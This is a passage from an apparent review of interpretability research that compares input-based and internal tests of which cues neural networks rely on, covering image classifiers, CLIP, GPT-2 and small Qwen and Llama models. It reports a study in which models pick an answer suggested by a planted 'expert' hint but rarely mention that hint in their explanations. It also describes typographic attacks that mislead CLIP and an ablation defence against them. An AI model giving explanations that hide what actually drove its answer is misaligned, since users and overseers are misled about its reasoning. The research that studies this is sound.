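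The paper counts local replacement as no longer working once W_l stays at or below 0.20 for three consecutive tested layers. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Pictures | Network | Pairs in which local replacement stops working | Median depth | Middle half of depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
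| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

A researcher who patched only at a depth of 0.8 would usually have concluded that the background hardly mattered, even though the same patch near the input would have shown that it did.

The cue's influence seems to have moved to other parts of the picture. The paper tracks this by measuring the share of the total difference in activations between the two runs that lies at the cue's location. In 79.6 to 88.5% of the pairs where both changes occurred, this share fell to half its starting value before local replacement stopped working. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a difference in activations need not affect the answer.

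In the vision transformer, W_l usually becomes small soon after the middle of the network. This timing is informative because the architecture guarantees only that W_l eventually reaches 0. The class token, which supplies the answer, is never replaced, and the other tokens can't affect the answer after the last layer, as in the counting transformer.

The result is more surprising for ResNet-50, because this network averages its last grid of activations over all positions before classifying, and the background often covers most of them. If W_l is still below 0.20 at the last layer, more than 80% of the background's effect must come from the few positions over the bird. Copying only those positions from the partner's run would test this.

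Several controls support the general pattern. It did not appear when the partner had another background of the same kind, such as a second lake, or when random regions of the same size were patched. However, the random regions are informative mainly for small cues, because a background that fills more than half the picture leaves no room for an equally large region elsewhere. Patching a wider area around the cue made local replacement work for longer, but it still stopped working in most pairs.

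The exact depth is less certain. Drawing the replacement backgrounds without regard to the label gave depths that correlated at 0.79 with the original ones across 2,312 pairs, and the median difference was 11% of the network's depth.

The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misread. The cue's influence persists after a local edit inside the network, because the network has already begun to process the cue and the edit comes too late to reach that influence. Changing the cue in the picture produces the whole of Δ, by definition.

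### A written word against a pictured object

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the route by which a cue's influence spreads, which *Inference Dynamics* does not do for the background. The cue is written words in pictures shown to CLIP. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a wrong word written on a photograph can change how it classifies the object. Attackers can exploit this, and Hufe and colleagues wanted a defence that required no retraining.

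They created a cue conflict between word and object by taking photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and writing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. They then identified and ablated the attention heads that carry information about the word. The table gives accuracy for four of the five models they tested, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Plain photographs | Wrong word added | Wrong word added, heads ablated | Plain photographs, heads ablated |
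|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.5% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 84.7% |

Adding the word reduced how often these models chose the object's class by 23 to 37 percentage points. The figures don't measure how often the models chose the word's class instead, and some errors may have occurred because the letters covered part of the object.

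Linear probes on the class token could decode both the object and the word. The object became gradually easier to decode from layer to layer, whereas the word became decodable quite suddenly in the second half of the network. By the final layer, a probe identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model. The probes therefore showed where in the network to look for how the word affects the answer.

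To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention in each head went to the text. In ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The word became much easier to decode only after the layers containing these heads.

The researchers then went down the ranking and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept an ablation if it improved accuracy on photographs with wrong words, and stopped before accuracy on plain photographs fell by one percentage point. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

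Ablating these heads recovered 60 to 73% of the accuracy that the four models in the table had lost because of the words. Accuracy on plain photographs barely changed, so general damage can't explain this. The gains also carried over to other sets of pictures, so they don't depend only on the pictures used to choose the heads. On three collections of real scenes with misleading words, accuracy rose by about 9 to 31 points. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and ablation raised it again by up to 19.3%.

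A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, and some of it can stay on the class token itself. In a second intervention, Hufe and colleagues set this share to values from 0 to 1 in the chosen heads and rescaled the rest. Raising the share made the word's class less probable, and lowering it made the class more probable. An edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to strengthen the word's influence as well as weaken it. The share also varies without intervention, depending on whether a picture contains text, so moderate values are fairly natural.

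Here the input and internal tests agree. The word affects the answer, and a small group of heads carries much of its effect. The loss that remains after ablation may come from other heads or from objects the word covers. Writing a meaningless string of the same size on the pictures would help separate these explanations. The ablation also leaves the word in the tokens for individual patches, so it could still influence systems that combine CLIP with a language model, some of which read those tokens directly.

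### A false statement against a stored fact

A language model can face a similar conflict between its prompt and what it learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The name "iPhone" is a cue for "Apple", the answer the model learned in training, and the false sentence is a cue for "Google". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence, much as Geirhos and colleagues kept only textures that their networks could recognise.

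GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The word "Redefine" is practically an instruction to give the false answer, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-2 generally follows its prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Ortu and colleagues examined the network's internal activations with the logit lens. This method takes activations from a middle layer and applies the network's final step, which converts them into a logit for every word. The logits show which words would score highest if the network stopped at that layer.

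In the early layers, the true answer appeared at the subject's position. At "iPhone" in the second sentence, the first MLP raised the true answer's logit from 0.9 to 1.93 on average. The false answer appeared at the position of the false word. At the last position, where the model predicts the next word, both logits rose from below 1 to about 15, and the false answer's logit began to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer. Attention blocks contributed more to this difference than MLPs did.

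The logit lens results suggest that the fact stays active but ends with a lower logit than the false word, even though the 96% could be read as a sign that the false sentence displaced the fact. The gap between the two logits is better evidence for this than the rise in both, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit lens also only reads activations, and Ortu and colleagues warn that it can misjudge a word's importance, especially in early layers.

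Ortu and colleagues also studied individual heads. The most active heads all attended to the false word, whichever answer they favoured. Those that favoured the fact did so mainly by lowering the false answer's logit, not by raising the true one's. A head's attention to a cue therefore doesn't show that the head supports it. Ranking heads by their attention to text was a useful first step in CLIP, but a similar ranking in GPT-2 would have mixed heads that favoured the fact with heads that favoured the false answer. In an intervention, Ortu and colleagues found that increasing a few individual attention values substantially strengthened the factual answer.

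In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model that Ortu and colleagues had also tested. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, they found much less specialised heads. Specialised heads may therefore settle such conflicts in some older models but not in language models generally.

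### A cue that changes the answer but rarely appears in the explanation

In GPT-2, both tests concerned the same prediction. But *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies two separate computations, one in which a language model answers a question and a later one in which it explains the answer. The main internal tests apply only to the explanation, so a negative result there would not contradict the evidence that the cue affects the answer.

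The cue is a sentence before a multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert reviewed the question and concluded that the answer is a certain option, which is always wrong. Models sometimes choose the named option even without the cue, about 22% of the time in the three main models, so Eftekharizadeh ran each of 2,116 questions with and without it. The table shows how much the cue raised this rate, how often the model's explanation attributed the answer to the expert, and how well a linear model could recover the named option from the activations.

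| Model | Rise in the named wrong answer | Explanations that mention the cue | R² for the named option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.94 |

The cue helps determine the answer, but the explanations don't mention it. The computation that produces an explanation may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. The text of the explanation isn't enough to tell which.

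For the internal test, the model receives the question, an answer line naming option X, and the start of an explanation, "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The answer line stays the same even if the model would have chosen another option, so an edit can change only the explanation. Eftekharizadeh compares a prompt in which the expert names X with one in which the expert names another wrong option, X′.

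The activations come from the last token of the question prompt, where the model gives its answer. If h_i(X) stands for the activations on question *i* when the expert names X, the linear model is

h_i(X′) − h_i(X) = β_X′ − β_X + error.

Each option letter has one vector β, shared by all questions. Taking the difference cancels whatever is specific to the question. An R² of 0.95 means that the vectors, fitted on other questions, accounted for 95% of the squared size of these differences. The table also shows that R² was nearly the same in the two Llama models, although the cue shifted the smaller model's answers less than half as much as the larger model's.

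To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh erased the direction β_X′ − β_X and measured the change in the next-word probabilities at the end of the explanation prompt. A score of 0 means no change towards the X′ version, and 1 means as much change as rewriting the prompt to name X′. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction scored 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which is only 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the prompt but clearly above zero. In all three repetitions, the effect was also larger than that of a random direction drawn to match how the activations vary. A researcher using only this control would probably have reported that the model uses the cue's direction when it explains its answer.

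### The scrambled-label control

Eftekharizadeh therefore added a stricter control that randomly shuffles the option letters for each question used in fitting. A difference produced by changing the expert's choice from A to C might then be labeled "D to B". The activations, fitting method, site and erasure stay the same, but the fitted direction has no systematic connection with the particular change from X to X′.

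Erasing the scrambled direction still produced 61 to 76% of the original effect. The median size of its edits was 0.83 to 1.04 times that of the real direction's edits, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain the result. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on having the letters right. Llama-3.2-3B failed the rule set before the test, which required the upper end of the 95% interval for the scrambled direction's share to be below 50%.

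The scrambled direction is a stricter control than a random one because it is still a weighted sum of real differences between activations under two cues. But the β vectors account for nearly all of those differences, so a scrambled direction is mostly a mixture of real option directions, and erasing it may remove some real information about the cue. The control therefore counts against a claim that the effect is specific to the change from X to X′, but part of the shared effect may still involve the cue. Eftekharizadeh calls the control a stress test and notes that it is also imperfect because shuffling each question separately links many more pairs of letters than the original data did.

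There was even less evidence that the other two main models use the direction. Erasing it in Qwen3-1.7B had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activations' component along the direction with its value under X′ had a statistically significant effect, but only about 0.01% as large as that of rewriting the prompt.

Patching from the answering computation into the explaining one also did not show that the cue's identity mattered. In an early experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the patch moved the output by 0.194 when the source prompt named the same option and by 0.189 when it named a different one. Both shifts came from misaligned token positions. After correction, the difference between the two kinds of source was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

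### One partial pass

Llama-3.2-1B, the model added later, met the rule on one of the two interventions. Erasing the direction had no clear effect, but replacing the component with its value under X′ gave a score of 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of rewriting the prompt. The scrambled direction produced only 16 to 23% of that score.

However, the scrambled direction's edits were only 36 to 39% as large as the real direction's. Even when two directions have the same length, replacing the component along each can change the activations by different amounts. If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have produced roughly 40 to 65% of the real effect, and the model might well have failed. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass under the rule but does not treat it as clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

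### Why failure means "not established"

The internal tests on the main models do not show that the models produce their explanations without using the cue. Removing one direction at one token leaves the expert's sentence in the prompt, where later layers can still use it. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer at which the named option was easiest to recover, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model. This choice favours layers whose activations still closely reflect the prompt's words. The explanation may depend on the cue elsewhere in the model or in a nonlinear form.

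The way the test is scored is another reason for caution. A score of 1 represents the change in the explanation's next-word probabilities when the prompt names X′ instead of X. The score is undefined if that change is zero, so for every scored question, rewriting the cue changed the probabilities for the explanation's first word at least slightly. There must therefore be some route from the cue to the explanation.

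It is less clear what information this path carries. With the answer line fixed at X, changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer. The explanation might change because of that disagreement rather than the particular letter. A researcher could separate the two by fixing the answer line at a third option and changing the expert's choice from one remaining wrong option to another, so that the expert disagrees with the answer both times.

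## Why the two kinds of test disagree and how to find the cause

In the study of the expert's hint, changing the input changed the models' answers a great deal, while editing activations barely changed their explanations. These results appear to disagree because the answer and the explanation come from different computations. Many other disagreements between input tests and internal tests also arise because each test measures a real but different effect.

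### What each test estimates

Let the toy network's weight on colour vary:

z = 2s + βc.

Flipping shape from −1 to +1 with colour fixed raises z by E_s = 4, and flipping colour the same way with shape fixed raises z by E_c = 2β.

- A conflict test scored by the answer gives the sign of E_s − E_c.
- A suppression test gives one cue's total effect, whatever route it takes through the network. Turning the picture grey is half of a flip, so it lowers z by β.
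- An intervention at one site gives the part of E_c that passes through that site. If two units carry colour with weights β₁ and β₂, which add up to β, patching the β₁ unit from an input of the opposite colour changes z by 2β₁.

Three values of β show how much the conflict test leaves open.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when s = +1 and c = −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Answer in every conflict | shape | shape | shape |
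| Probability of the shape's answer in a conflict | 88% | 73% | 52% |
| Fall in score when colour flips from +1 to −1 | 0 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy when shape is set to 0 | chance | 100% | 100% |
| Colour strength at which the answer switches | none | 2 | 1.05 |

All three networks have a shape bias of 100%, but the network with β = 0 ignores colour, while the one with β = 1.9 relies on colour 95% as much as on shape. The last row shows how to recover this difference from the networks' answers alone. A network's answer switches when colour's strength reaches 2/β, so a researcher who finds the switching point can calculate β relative to the weight on shape.

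A site intervention can also mislead when several units share a feature. Suppose one network has β = 1.9 and splits colour equally between two units, while another has β = 1 and carries colour in a single unit. Patching one colour unit lowers the score by 1.9 in the first network and by 2 in the second, although the first relies on colour almost twice as much.

Steering can seem to contradict the conflict test. With β = 1.9 and both cues at +1, the score is 3.9. Moving the colour signal by 2, from +1 to its natural opposite value of −1, lowers the score to 0.1, so the answer still follows shape. Moving the signal by 2.1 flips the answer. One researcher could therefore correctly report that colour never decides the answer, and another that a colour edit reverses it.

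These sums are simple because the toy network adds its cues. In a network whose cues interact, the effect of colour also depends on the shape it appears with.

### Effects that the top answer hides

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured the same kind of gap in a language model. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital, and Yavuz recorded the margin, the correct option's logit minus the other's. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. A margin that shrinks by 27% is still positive, so recording only the chosen option would have shown no effect.

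Counting changed answers also mixes up the size of an effect with the model's confidence. In a second experiment, Yavuz tested three small models on questions with an intermediate step, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to Paris via France. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 of their subsets. In 28 cases, the full set made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but it is what one would expect if a small effect is enough to change an answer when the model has low confidence in it.

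An effect on the margin can be clearly measurable but too small to change any of the network's answers. It is therefore best to report both the change in the logits and the share of answers that change.

### Tracing a disagreement

A researcher can start by patching every position of one layer, which must reproduce the effect of changing the input. A mismatch points to an error in the code or to different inputs or output measures in the two tests. Once the results match, the researcher can patch fewer activations at each step. The step at which the effect disappears shows which activations carried it.

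*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a 2026 position paper, lists three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch activates no dormant routes, and the measured output reflects the property of interest. Most of the patterns below arise when one of these assumptions fails.

| What the tests show | Likely explanations | Next test |
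|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes the cue, but neither changing the input nor ablating the site has an effect | The network does not use the cue, or another cue makes up for it | Flip the cue while weakening the others, and read the logits |
| The input change has an effect, but no single site does | Backups, or a cue spread over many sites | Patch a whole layer, then smaller and smaller parts of it |
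| The input change has an effect, but patching the cue's location in a late layer does not | The influence has already moved elsewhere | Patch the same location in earlier layers |
| The input change has an effect, but a linear probe fails | A nonlinear or scattered code | Patch the layer from an input that differs only in the cue |
| The input change has no effect, but steering does | A silent pathway, an untested range of inputs, or routes that cancel | Look for inputs that produce the steered activations, and edit all routes together |
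| Zeroing a site has a large effect, but values from other inputs do not | The site supplies a nearly constant signal | Patch from an input that differs only in the cue |
| The answer always follows one cue, but patching the other changes the score | The losing cue has less weight, but some | Strengthen it until the answer switches |
| The input change has an effect, but patching the direction named after the cue does not, or the reverse | The edit and the direction stand for different properties | Vary each property separately |
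| A trained mapping fits an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task | The mapping does the computing | Test new content, a simpler mapping and random weights |
| The two tests agree, but the network behaves differently in use | Inputs outside the tested range | Repeat both tests on inputs from the new setting |

Yavuz's 12 neurons illustrate the row on nearly constant signals. They had a larger effect than the random neurons, and their effects were additive and held on reworded and new questions, all of which would normally be evidence that the model relies on them. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions left the margin unchanged. Their activations typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed the signal to answer, but the signal carried almost no information about which capital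 was correct.

Patching matching content is a stricter test, but it still needs a control. In the questions with an intermediate step, Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question, whose answer is "France". The model then began its answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never had this effect. But values from an unrelated question also removed 85% to 92% of the typical margin, so much of the patch's effect was damage to the right answer, which any mismatched content could have caused.

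### When the cue and the direction do not match

The disagreements that are hardest to notice arise when the two tests use the same name for different properties. Suppose a researcher makes red and blue versions of each picture, and the blue ones also come out darker. The network computes z = 2s + b, where b is brightness and s does not depend on colour. Changing a picture from red to blue lowers b, and therefore the score, by 2, so the input test suggests that the network relies on colour. The researcher then finds a direction that encodes only hue, patches it, and sees no effect. Both measurements are correct, but they differ because the input edit changed hue and brightness together, while the patch changed only hue.

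To separate the effects of hue and brightness, the researcher makes pictures with all four combinations and records the network's output and the value along the direction for each one. In these pictures, the output changes only with brightness, and the value along the direction changes only with hue. The same check helps with impure conflict pictures, such as textures that contain pieces of outline.

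Researchers can also mislabel a direction because it passes an intervention test. *Parasite Features* (2026) studies mappings that researchers train to find a hypothesised variable in a network's activations. These mappings can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable. In one of the paper's tasks, a mapping let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The patch changed the verb as predicted, but this does not show that the network normally chooses the verb's number that way. More flexible mappings made such results more likely.

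### Inputs outside the tested range

Now add a unit to a network that otherwise ignores colour:

z = 2s − 5 max(0, c − 1).

For c = −1, 0 or 1, the new unit is 0 and the score is 2s. Conflict tests, suppression tests and patching activations from any of these inputs all show no reliance on colour. Setting the unit to 1 by hand lowers the score by 5 and can flip the answer. These results alone do not distinguish the unit from a silent pathway that no input could activate. A picture with twice the usual colour strength does activate the unit, and with s = +1 the score becomes −3.

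When steering has an effect that no tested input reproduces, the next step is to search for an input that does. Finding one would show that the earlier negative result holds only for the original range of inputs. A failed search makes a silent pathway more likely, but such an input may still exist.

### Harding's criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have a more demanding notion than reliance, namely representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns it into three criteria that researchers can test:

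- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
- **Use:** the system uses that information for its task. Reducing the information, while leaving the rest of the activations' content alone, should make the output worse in an expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. On an input that the system gets wrong for this reason, correcting them should improve the output.

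Removing a feature shows that a model uses it only if the output changes in an expected way. Suppose a model is completing "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model had strongly preferred "is" and now gives "is" and "are" similar probabilities, that supports the claim that it uses this information. If it switches from "is" to "was", grammatical number doesn't explain the change, because both verbs are singular.

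The tests so far have mostly left out the criterion of misrepresentation, which can explain some failures. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations to represent a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. If the activations already represent a noun, the error must have another cause. The maze agent did not go to the cheese even though one of its channels had marked the location correctly, so that channel, at least, did not misrepresent where the cheese was.

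Harding also points out that researchers who patch from another input tacitly assume the network represented that input correctly. If the network represented the elephant skin in the source picture as bark, the patch inserts a representation of bark, and a researcher expecting "elephant" will wrongly conclude that the site doesn't carry texture.

The criteria are difficult to meet fully because Harding's intervention would have to reduce the information for every plausible way of decoding it and leave all other properties untouched. In practice, researchers train several probes and choose a limited list of properties to check, so the evidence comes in degrees. *Representation in large language models* raises the more basic objection that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion. The loss of generality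 matters little for reliance, because reliance already depends on which output and inputs are being considered.

### When several internal explanations fit

Even a careful internal test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that might compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simpler logical steps. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, all of which passed every interchange intervention.

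Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case where two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other and therefore equally simple.

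This result is less of a problem for claims about reliance than for claims about mechanism. Flipping either input of the XOR network always flips its answer, so the network relies on both inputs, whichever of the thousands of explanations one prefers. The tests leave open which units compute the answer and by which steps.

The problem isn't confined to tiny networks. In 17 of 28 cases, Yavuz found non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each change a language model's answer. But different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models as they copied a word from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from runs with common words and others from runs with rare ones. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others.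 In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt when one cue was present and to answer from memory when another was. In six networks where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the method found different circuits that could not replace each other. This makes their negative result for copying much more convincing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits can replace each other, because comparing their components will not show it.

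### A mapping that fits everything

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable along directions in the activations, which amounts to rotating them before making the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by allowing any reversible transformation instead of a rotation. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a transformation can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer still distinguishes all the inputs and that some setting of its activations can produce each output.

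If the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough mapping can compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, then set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The match is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem in their experiments, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't complete "gave it to" with the right name. A behavioural test would have found no sign of the ability. Rotations gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the model's own during training. The mapping's accuracy also fell sharply on names it had not seen in training. Both observations suggest useful controls, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the restriction to linear mappings in general.

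Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each mapping provides a way to control it. But they argue that such a claim, though true, may explain very little, because a good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs and a contrived mapping usually will not. This reply seems right, but it means that passing an interchange test is no longer enough to show that an explanation is worth having. The explanation must also predict behaviour on unseen inputs.

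*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when an algorithm and a network agree under all matched interventions, the agreement does not by itself show which part of the network represents each variable. To show this, a researcher needs an explicit assignment of parts to variables and further reasons to prefer that assignment.

### Which evidence should decide

One could hold that every claim about a model's internals must be judged by how the model behaves on inputs. Reliance is by definition what happens when a cue changes, so a direction that changes nothing on any real input has no bearing on it. The random Pythia models strongly support this view, because the internal score was perfect even though the models had no ability for it to explain.

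One argument for internal evidence is that nobody can test every input. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress that researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and usually want to know what it will do in other settings or after more training. The network with the extra colour unit passed every input test until the colour became stronger than usual, but the risk was visible in its weights from the beginning. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which locating causal variables helped to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is given in a different currency.

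A third position is that the two kinds of evidence complement each other, because each can answer questions the other leaves open. For internal evidence, Hu and colleagues set out the questions a researcher works through to get from an interpretability finding to a claim about a mechanism. The researcher first asks how far the result depends on how it was measured, and whether neurons, directions or circuits are the right thing to study. The next questions are whether the network uses the information, what each component does with it, and how the components depend on one another. Finally, the researcher checks what stays the same under other conditions, and may then reconsider what to study.

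Their examples from neuroscience show why a single intervention may not answer these questions. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing also disturbed other circuits, so its effect overstated what the region contributes. In mice preparing to move, activity in one half of the brain recovered after researchers briefly silenced that half, but when they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one half at a time could not have shown that each half can restore the other.

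The complementary view is the most convincing, but which kind of evidence is stronger depends on the question. A well-made input test is decisive about which features a network relies on over a stated set of inputs. If an internal test disagrees, it has missed a path through which a feature affects the output, or it has measured something else. For inputs nobody has tried, researchers can use internal evidence to predict which ones are worth testing, then check the prediction with new input tests. Only internal evidence can show where in the network a cue acts.

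### When there is no single answer

Some disagreements remain after all these checks because the question itself is incomplete. Let shape and colour each be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let

z = max(s, c).

Colour affects this network's output only when shape is absent, and then it determines the output entirely. The network's reliance on colour therefore differs between the two cases, and an average over them depends on how often each occurs. The maze agent is a similar but less clear-cut example, since whether it went for the cheese or the corner depended on where the cheese was.

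A different kind of indeterminacy arises when two properties always occur together. Every triangle has three sides and three corners, so testing a network on pictures of triangles cannot show which of the two it relies on. Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two correlated properties a set of activations represents. Before accepting that, a researcher should try to separate the properties, for instance with pictures of three lines that do not meet. A consistent response to such pictures would settle the question for them, but the network may treat ordinary triangles differently.

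The network with β = 1.9 is not a case of this kind, although its tests seem to disagree. We can say exactly which feature it relies on once we specify whether we mean the score or the top answer.
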